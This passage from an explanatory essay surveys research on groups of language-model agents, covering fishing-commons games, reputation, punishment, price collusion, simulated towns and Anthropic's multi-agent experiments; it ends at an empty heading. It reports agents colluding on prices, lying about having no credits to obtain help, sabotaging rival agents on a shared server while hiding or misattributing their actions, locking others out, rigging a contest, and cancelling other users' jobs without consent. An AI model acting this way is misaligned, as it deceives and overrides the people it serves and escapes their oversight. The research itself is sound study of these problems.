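If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can keep taking that amount forever. Here each agent takes 11 tons instead.

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each agent catches 39 tons, when it could have caught 120 in a year. The lake empties quickly because missing fish don't breed. If the stock is d tons short of 100 and the agents catch x tons more than 50, the next month's shortfall is 2d + 2x. The doubling of d is a reinforcing loop, and a small excess catch can start it. If only one agent takes 11 tons each month and the others take 10, the lake is empty in the sixth month.

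Agents can create a balancing loop by catching less when the stock falls. For example, when the lake holds 90 tons, a total catch of 40 brings it back to 100. A fixed quota doesn't adjust to the stock. If each agent always catches eight tons, the tipping point is 80 tons. A lake that starts with 81 tons fills up, while one that starts with 79 is empty in the seventh month.

An agent has an incentive to overfish because it can gain even when the group loses. Suppose one of five agents takes an extra ton from a full lake, and the group refills the lake the next month by catching two tons less, with the reduction split equally. The agent that overfished gains 1 ton and gives up 0.4, while each of the others loses 0.4. If all five take an extra ton, each gains 1 ton and gives up 2.

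Selfish agents will not necessarily empty the lake, because doing so would also end their own future catch. According to the economic theory summarised in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), users who ignore their effect on others may waste some of a resource's value, but they exhaust it only if they care too little about the future. If a group of agents does exhaust its resource, the cause may therefore be impatience, distrust or a failure to foresee the consequences.

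### What GovSim found, and how newer models do

In each GovSim run, the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then discussed it. A run ended after 12 months or when the stock fell below 5. GovSim also included a shared pasture and a river that factories polluted, both with the same arithmetic as the lake. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model, with all five agents running on that model.

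GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in eight of 15 runs (53.3%), one more than Claude 3 Opus (46.7%). GPT-4 Turbo lasted the year in 40% of runs, Qwen 110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. Eight other models, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, never did. Most of them used up the resource in about a month, taking nearly everything at once rather than sliding gradually into overuse as in the table above.

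Piatti and colleagues think the models failed to foresee how their actions would affect the group. When they asked each model to choose a catch on its own, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Groups lasted four months longer on average when the researchers added a sentence to the agents' memories about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The researchers present this as a form of moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it.

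Discussion also helped, as the four best models overused the resource 22% more without it. In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, and this limit provides the balancing loop that the lake lacks.

Cooperation did not always hold when a newcomer joined. Four GPT-4o agents settled into a routine for three months, then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the catches became much less equal. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but reduced it after the others objected.

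Newer models have played modified versions of the game. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a lake with the same regrowth. Each agent also needed seven units of fish a round, and dropped out if it ran short and had no savings left. Groups reached the end of round 12 in 72.5% of 40 runs, compared with an average of 13% for the 13 models in GovSim's main results. The rules differ, and the older models also played the pasture and river scenarios, where they did worse than on the lake, but the gap is large enough that the newer models are probably better at sharing a limited resource.

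Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. This result is promising but tentative, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Laws made almost no difference when the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28 units, enough for four of the five agents. At least one agent starved in 39 of the 40 runs with laws and in every run without them. The agents often proposed to exile a member, but laws passed only 1.6% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be exiled. When Rehm replayed votes on one law, it passed 8% of the time if it would remove a named agent immediately and 55% of the time if the removal would come later.

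It is unclear whether an aligned agent should vote for exile. A shared fund of 100 units mostly removed the need to decide, because the shortage was at most seven units a round and the fund could cover it for all 12 rounds. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the fund. Nobody starved in 11 of 40 runs with the fund, and in ten of those runs the group kept all five members.

Unequal power can also keep agents from sustaining a shared resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool worth $120 that doubled after each round, for up to 12 rounds. When the agents had equal power, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B lasted all 12 rounds in all five runs, and o4-mini did so in two. Borah then made one agent a "king", who saw the others' choices before taking as much as it liked. GPT-4o still lasted in every run and o3 in two of five,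 but GPT-5 and the other three models never did.

The perfect scores among equals do not show that models have solved GovSim. Borah's agents also earned an equal share of whatever they left in the pool. Taking $3 brought an agent $1 but cost it $0.75 of its share, a net gain of only $0.25. GPT-4o lasted in about half of its GovSim runs but in all of Borah's. Five runs is also a small sample, since a group with only a 55% chance of lasting would last in all five about once in 20 attempts.

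Elected leadership can help a group manage a shared resource. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that policies chosen by election gave the best welfare and survival in a similar game, and that agents whose goal was to maximise the group's reward were elected most often. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that groups sharing finite resources need well-designed institutions as well as aligned members. Borah's results with kings support part of this argument, since the same model succeeded or failed depending on who could take what.

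### Reputation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that changes what agents know about each other. After each meeting, an agent writes short descriptions of its partner and itself, and gives each of them a score from −1 to 1. It can also pass on its opinion of the partner as gossip, and it decides whether it would deal with the partner again.

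The researchers tested 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, some with prosocial instructions and some with selfish ones. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, or made investment deals in which one side could break its promise. The researchers ran each scenario five times. The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment in the last five rounds.

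| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents began with no connections. With RepuNet, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and left those with low reputations at the edges or cut off. As when people can cut ties to defectors on a changing network, the agents had a reason to behave well, because a good reputation brought them partners. Cooperation therefore reinforces itself, and defectors gain less because they drive away the agents they would exploit.

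Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive. Agents learned from it whom to trust more often than whom to avoid. The large effect of reputation is clearer, but its cause is uncertain. Writing down its own reputation may prompt a model to behave well even if no other agent can act on it. An experiment in which agents kept these notes but chose partners at random would separate the effect of writing the notes from the effect of others acting on them.

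Avoiding a bad partner is also less useful in a commons than in trade. An agent that overfishes can keep fishing even if the others refuse to deal with it. Reputation would protect the lake only if a greedy agent valued its other relationships enough to catch less, or if the group could deny it access.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with repeated play, contracts and a mediator across four social dilemmas and six recent models. Without any of these arrangements, all the models defected. Repeated play helped much less when partners changed. Contracts and the mediator were the most effective. Agents can let the mediator decide for them, and it cooperates or defects depending on which other agents have done the same.

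A contract can remove the dilemma. Suppose that, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay it 3. The defector then keeps 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other agent does. But somebody has to observe the defection and collect the payment.

### Punishment

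Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied agents that could choose whether to be subject to punishments and rewards. The agents played a *public goods game*, in which they put money into a common pool instead of taking from one. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running the same model received 20 tokens each and chose between two groups. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among them. In one group, each member also received 20 more tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent gave another member one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

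If all seven agents join the same group, a contributor gets back only 1.6/7, or 0.23, of each token it puts in. An agent that contributes nothing saves 15.4 tokens a round, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to punish it. Although punishing takes only one token, each agent would still be better off leaving it to the others.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
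|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the other models. In its reasoning, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in the group without sanctions. The researchers conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, although its result at the highest setting comes from a single run. The models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-off dilemmas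 whether or not they use reasoning.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether punishment works on language models. GPT-4o agents almost always joined the group with sanctions and then practically never punished anyone. They may have contributed because they could be punished, or they may have been willing to contribute anyway. Punishment can also cancel the gains from cooperation, since each token spent on it reduces the group's total earnings by four. At the highest reasoning setting, o3-mini agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

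### Copying successful agents, and planting cooperative ones

Agents may also learn to cooperate from one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes used a *donor game*, in which one agent can give some of its resources to another, who receives twice the amount given. Agents had some information about how a recipient had treated others. After each generation, the most successful agents survived, and new agents drew on the survivors' strategies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such selection can produce a variety of social norms.

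Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model, as one would expect from a reinforcing loop. Whichever agents do well in the first generation, generous or stingy, the next generation starts out more like them. Copying successful agents favours generosity only if donors give less to agents who gave little.

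Tewolde and colleagues tested this kind of selection with *replicator dynamics*, a model in which types with above-average payoffs become a larger share of the population. Selection favours defection in an unmodified dilemma, but it increased cooperation when one of their four arrangements was in place.

Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, in *Alignment Propagation*, tried to spread cooperation by putting a specially trained "seed" agent among untrained ones. They fine-tuned the seed on examples of cooperative play from a stronger model. In a group dilemma with open discussion, one seed raised cooperation from 26% to 62%, and five seeds raised it to 96%. They also tested seeds, without further training, in Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents compete for resources and bargain in pairs. There, 91.5% of trades succeeded, compared with 21.6% for an untrained baseline.

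Some of the rise comes from the seeds' own moves. In a group of five, for example, one seed that always cooperated would raise the average from 26% to 41% even if it influenced nobody. An average of 62% would mean that the other four had doubled their cooperation, from 26% to about 53%. If all five agents were seeds, there would be nobody left to influence. The fairest measure of propagation is therefore the behaviour of the untrained agents alone.

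Seeds had to make up 20% of a group to shift it when all agents heard the discussion, but about 50% when agents bargained in pairs. A seed that speaks to everyone reaches more agents at once. An agent trained to be selfish would too, so open discussion could also make a group easier to corrupt.

### Simulated towns that ran for days

The games above have a few kinds of move and last for minutes or hours. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town to study agents for longer. Ten agents lived there for 15 days, with over 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools. They needed energy to survive, and could trade credits, propose laws, steal, fight and burn down buildings. The rules prohibited theft and violence, but nothing enforced them.

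The researchers compared five towns with the same rules and roles. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. The crime counts below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a blog post by Emergence AI, the company that developed the simulation.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 |
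| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352, or 237 in the paper |

Violence alone does not explain why the Grok town collapsed, because the Gemini agents committed crimes at the same rate, about 46 a day, and all survived. Agents in this world die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they died out as completely as the Grok agents because they neglected to do what survival required.

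The Claude agents had the most orderly town. They voted on 58 proposals and cast 98% of their votes in favour, which the developers see as a sign of rubber-stamping. In 18 confirmed cases, an agent asked others for credits by falsely claiming that it had none and would shut down. The developers point out that this is the highest number in any town, but the Grok town had four cases in about four days, so the daily rates were similar. This kind of deception exploits other agents' willingness to help, and crime counts don't include it.

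Akkil and colleagues' boldest conclusion, drawn from the mixed town, is that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents' rate rose from zero to 0.04%. The Claude increase consists of three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. The mixed town also shows how much agents on the same model can differ. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 offences, while a third Gemini agent committed only three.

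The developers ran each town "several times" and report one run of each in detail. They found the same general pattern every time, but they make no statistical claims about which model is better. They used mostly small, cheap models, so the results may not apply to each company's best models.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town from the published material and ran it 79 times, using only Grok agents. Results varied widely between runs with identical rules, so single runs should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers also added enforcement. When the software refused every criminal action, no crimes occurred, as expected. Punishing agents after a crime is a more interesting test because it works only if they respond to the punishment.

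In one set of runs, punishment did not deter the main offender, a single agent that committed between 86% and 100% of all crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time between a punishment and the punished agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time, and offenders went on to target the agents that had reported them. The researchers attribute the main offender's behaviour partly to its prompt, so punishment might work better on agents whose prompts push them less towards crime.

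Enforcement also depends on who runs it. In the last set of experiments, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against other agents. The other agents kept filing reports and never proposed removing the host's agents, although they could have. When every organisation checked a shared record of actions for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed that record system, and the agents had no way to attack it.

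## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

The simulated towns combined so many activities that their failures are hard to trace to single causes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes smaller experiments in which groups of Claude agents shared a job queue, set prices, pooled information, wrote software and competed for control of a server. Most groups consisted of copies of one model. The Mythos models are the most capable of those tested, above the Opus and Sonnet lines.

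### When identical agents make the same choice

Agents that run the same model with similar instructions tend to do the same thing, even without communicating. In one experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and each had to name a branch (a separate working copy of some code). Eighteen picked the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

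Agents have to see each other's answers to follow a majority, but this kind of similarity comes from the agents themselves and doesn't require any connection between them. It is harmless in story titles, but it makes joint failures far more likely. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain bad decision. The chance that at least half of them make it is about one in 28 million if they decide independently, but 10% if they always decide alike. Tests of single agents would not reveal the difference, because the average number of bad decisions is three in both cases.

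In the job queue, similar agents also affected one another because they had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

The loop is reinforcing because each agent's requests crowd out those of the other agents, which gives them a reason to send more. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate and the system picks requests at random, so each agent gets 10% of the places. An agent that doubles its rate gets about 18%. If all ten double their rates, each is back at 10%, the system has twice as many requests to handle, and each agent has the same incentive to double again. Agents could create a balancing loop by waiting longer after every rejection. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree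 on such rules, but adds that this would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. Similarity makes a group's behaviour uniform, but that behaviour can also be cooperative. If two agents are certain to choose alike, cooperating is better, because with the usual payoffs they get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, copies of a model cooperated almost all the time once they could see one past round.

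Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. This variation would help only where it affects the decision in question.

### How sellers keep prices high

Before anyone used language models to set prices, economists had found that pricing programs could keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used *Q-learning*, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays and increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), these programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level, communicating only through the prices themselves. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) points out that such programs often need long training and that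 competitors might exploit them. A language model can start setting prices straight away.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a *Bertrand game*, in which sellers choose prices and buyers favour the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they read a public list of prices and matched each other's prices to the penny.

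A balancing loop keeps the price up, since a price cut provokes cuts from the other sellers that remove the gain. Suppose n sellers of the same product share a profit of M in each round. A seller that undercuts the rest slightly takes nearly all of M once, and then everyone cuts prices until nobody makes a profit. If δ is again the chance of another round, the high price lasts when

M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

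The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.88 for eight. If sellers can match a price cut before many buyers notice it, a seller gains even less by undercutting. A public price list therefore helps sellers watch each other as well as helping buyers compare prices.

Matching prices do not prove collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs would also end up at the same price, at or just above 10. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but does not report how high prices were without the private channel. Keppo and colleagues measured both whether prices converged and how far they stayed above the competitive level. Most of their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They instructed "patient" sellers to maximise long-term profit and short-sighted ones to maximise immediate profit.

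| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient, one a larger model than the other | 21% |

Three sellers reached higher prices than two, but collusion weakened with four or more, consistent with the threshold. It also weakened when the sellers differed in their aims, their information or the kind of program they used. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues note that margins in the German petrol market rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing programs. A competition authority therefore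 has some reason to worry if every seller in a market uses the same pricing agent.

Small changes in wording can also affect the prices agents set. Garra describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 sellers wrote plans for themselves between rounds. When the researchers inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's plans, it set higher prices, so the written reasoning seems to have influenced the decision. Garra repeated the basic experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using two versions of the instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. When the instructions warned against undermining profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% when they mentioned that lower prices attract more sales.

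Garra also tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging sellers for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active new competitor worked best and pushed prices below the competitive level for the enlarged market.

### Public rules and penalties

If agents collude because they benefit from it, an outside body can try to remove the benefit. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that agents that each pass an alignment test can still drift into collusion, and that audits of single agents won't detect it. They propose a *governance graph*, which sets out what agents may do, how they are monitored and what rewards or penalties follow.

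The proposal's graph has nodes for an agent's possible legal statuses and edges for the permitted changes between them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in a simulated market in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same short title. Two firms each decided how much to produce of two goods, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, so that each makes mostly one good and has little competition for it. One program checked public data on output, prices and market shares for signs of collusion. Another moved offenders through a series of penalties, from a warning to a fine and then a suspension. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a fined firm could return to good standing. Every firm could read the rules, and a permanent log recorded each penalty.

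Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected cost of the penalty. If colluding brings an extra 100 a round and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty must cost at least 400. But they define p over a monitoring period, which may last several rounds. If the firms can collude for five rounds before any penalty, they gain 500, and the penalty has to cost 2,000.

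The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings, with 90 runs in each condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised and dominated single goods than competing firms would. Without rules, the average score was 3.1 and half of the runs were severe. With the governance graph, the average fell to 1.8 and five of the 90 runs (5.6%) were severe. A written ban with no penalties did not reliably reduce collusion.

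The reduction is large, but the score measures the same kind of market division that the monitoring program looked for, not whether the firms found other ways to keep profits high. An average of 1.8 is also close to the level that the researchers label moderate. The evidence on written bans is more mixed than their result suggests, since Garra's warning helped somewhat, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini sellers responded to instructions to avoid collusion. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth including, but a regulator should not rely on it.

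Penalties also need somebody with power over every firm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A governance graph fits the first two. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can suspend an agent. Even an enforcer with that power can cheat, as the host did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town. A public rulebook and log would make cheating easier to notice, but another body would still have to act on it.

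### Why groups overlook what one member knows

Groups of agents can also fail when they all want the same result. Anthropic tested this with *hidden profiles*, a type of problem from research on human groups. Suppose four agents choose between two job candidates. They all know the same three strengths of the first candidate, and each also knows a different strength of the second. Each agent therefore prefers the first candidate, though together they know four strengths of the second.

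In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed similar choices about hiring, investments or property and then voted. Each model played 400 times. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the facts they shared favored the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could judge the evidence when they had all of it.

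Agents in these groups either didn't mention their private facts or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree. This reinforcing loop resembles the one that produced conformity in De Marzo and colleagues' groups, but here each agent held evidence that could have changed the result.

Telling agents to trust each other more would not be a safe solution. In another experiment, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The sources followed a script and did not react to the agent, so this network had no feedback loop.

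An agent that believed everybody would take a colleague's private fact more seriously, but it would also believe the liar. Anthropic argues that people handle this with institutions, such as courts that discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness. Agents have few such institutions. A commentary on the study, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, proposes a harder test with 30 to 50 sources, some of which tell the same false story. This would be a useful addition because the single liar in Anthropic's test eventually contradicts two honest sources, while a group of liars could confirm one another.

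### Working on the same project

Agents can share work well when they do not depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. For comparison, it ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The agents working alone found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million.

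About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas that the separate agents had to search. Within those areas, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone. Agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw.

Building a game together was harder, because one agent's changes could conflict with another's. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game, and the older models completed a smaller share of their changes as the groups grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but added few of them to the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far fewer conflicts, mainly because each agent kept to its own files, which removed most of the edges in the network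 of agents. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes.

All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. In earlier research on simulated consulting and software teams, Anthropic found that groups of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent, so working well together is not a measure of alignment.

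### Three agents, one server

The most serious failures occurred in an experiment where agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

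The agents are the nodes, and the server provides the edges, since each agent sees what the others do to its work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others', using more aggressive methods as the conflict went on. Some hid what they were doing or made it look as if another agent had done it.

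The agents misinterpreted the evidence. An agent that finds its version replaced learns very little about motives, because a colleague with a different instruction would replace it just as a saboteur would. But once the agent responds with sabotage, the others have good reason to suspect it, and their response then seems to confirm its own suspicion. This loop resembles the echo of one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players, except that each reply can be harsher than the last.

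Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- *Force*: one agent locked the others out.
- *Withdrawal*: all but one agent gave up.
- *Truce*: all the agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.
- *Unsettled*: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

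When one agent wins by force, its principal gets their chosen language and the other two principals get nothing, although nobody has decided that this principal's request should come first. If the other agents withdraw instead, the result is the same with less damage, and the agent that escalates longest benefits from their restraint.

#### What ends the escalation

The conflict usually began to ease when an agent realised that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. In many of the successful runs, agents left written apologies, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

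The explanation matters because it gives the other agents a better account of what they have already seen, and the clean-up matters because it prevents new grounds for suspicion. One agent can't make a truce alone, though. If it stands down while another keeps escalating, it has only withdrawn. Copies of the same model may reach a truce more easily than a mixed group would, because an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the rest. Anthropic's runs never mixed models, so they don't test this.

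Anthropic concludes that restraint and capability are largely separate, although the 98% figure might suggest that more capable models are more restrained. According to the commentary on the study, Sonnet 5, from a less capable line, had the second-highest share of truces. Mythos agents also often locked the others out before reaching a truce. Anthropic counts such runs as truces in its chart, although a lockout on a real server could do damage before anyone reversed it.

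A more capable agent is better at carrying out whatever it decides to do, including using force. To hold back, it also has to consider what the other agents know and how they will react, and be willing to leave its instruction unfulfilled. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the server unusable. Anthropic sees a tension in developers wanting agents to solve problems without help and also to stop and ask when the situation is unclear.

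Even a truce may not be what the agents' principals want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust considered which measures would look neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their instructions. The agents had settled a disagreement between their principals without asking them, and one of them had tried to tilt the result. A better score would distinguish truces in which the agents refer the question to a person from those in which they decide it themselves.

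### One agent each, or one agent for everybody

Most conflicts between users are milder than the one over the server and leave room for compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such cases in 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It compared one agent serving all the users with a team that had a separate agent for each user. The table gives results for teams whose agents could exchange messages. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up their slot got a new one.

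| Setting | Opus 5: one for all | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one for all | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, group food orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. The failures had different causes and different fixes.

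#### Nobody sets the priorities

In the first setting, teams of 4 to 16 agents working for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Without messages, the teams achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. With messages, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6.

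Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With this lead, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but the largest teams did not. The original teams probably lacked an agent that took responsibility for the whole budget.

The OpenAI and Alibaba agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. Selecting agents by the group's total score would therefore favour those that interfere with other users' jobs.

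The software release needed a similar fix. Four agents shared the machines that tested their code and could not finish every change before the deadline. Once all four agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead had dropped the last item, the teams reached 97% with both models, more than the single agent did.

#### Agents have the facts but don't act

The clinic had no free appointments, so an agent had to move a routine patient to make room for an urgent one. In some scenarios, the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient, at least one agent knew all the relevant facts by the end. Agents here often put the patient off to a later day despite having the facts, whereas the hidden-profile groups never pooled theirs.

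More communication did not necessarily help. On the runs available for both, Opus 5 teams that could not send messages succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that could. The teams without messaging could still read shared patient notes, which gave their agents another connection to each other.

The most effective fix was a set of standing instructions to give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before the call ended. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both teams scored higher than the single agent, but the single agent had not received these instructions, so the comparison does not show that a team outperforms a single agent with equally good procedures.

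#### The message arrives too late

In the group orders, one user might ask for only a side dish, or offer to pay more so that others could pay less. The request reached the agent placing the order in 94% to 99% of runs, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%, because it could check out before reading its new messages. The agent honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had seen it, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not.

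Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. This time, 73% of them succeeded for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5. When the orders were rerun without the check, 46% and 30% succeeded, so the check accounts for only part of the recovery. Letting only a lead agent place the order, which resembles the fix for the shared budget, helped no more than a plain rerun.

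#### When a single agent is not an option

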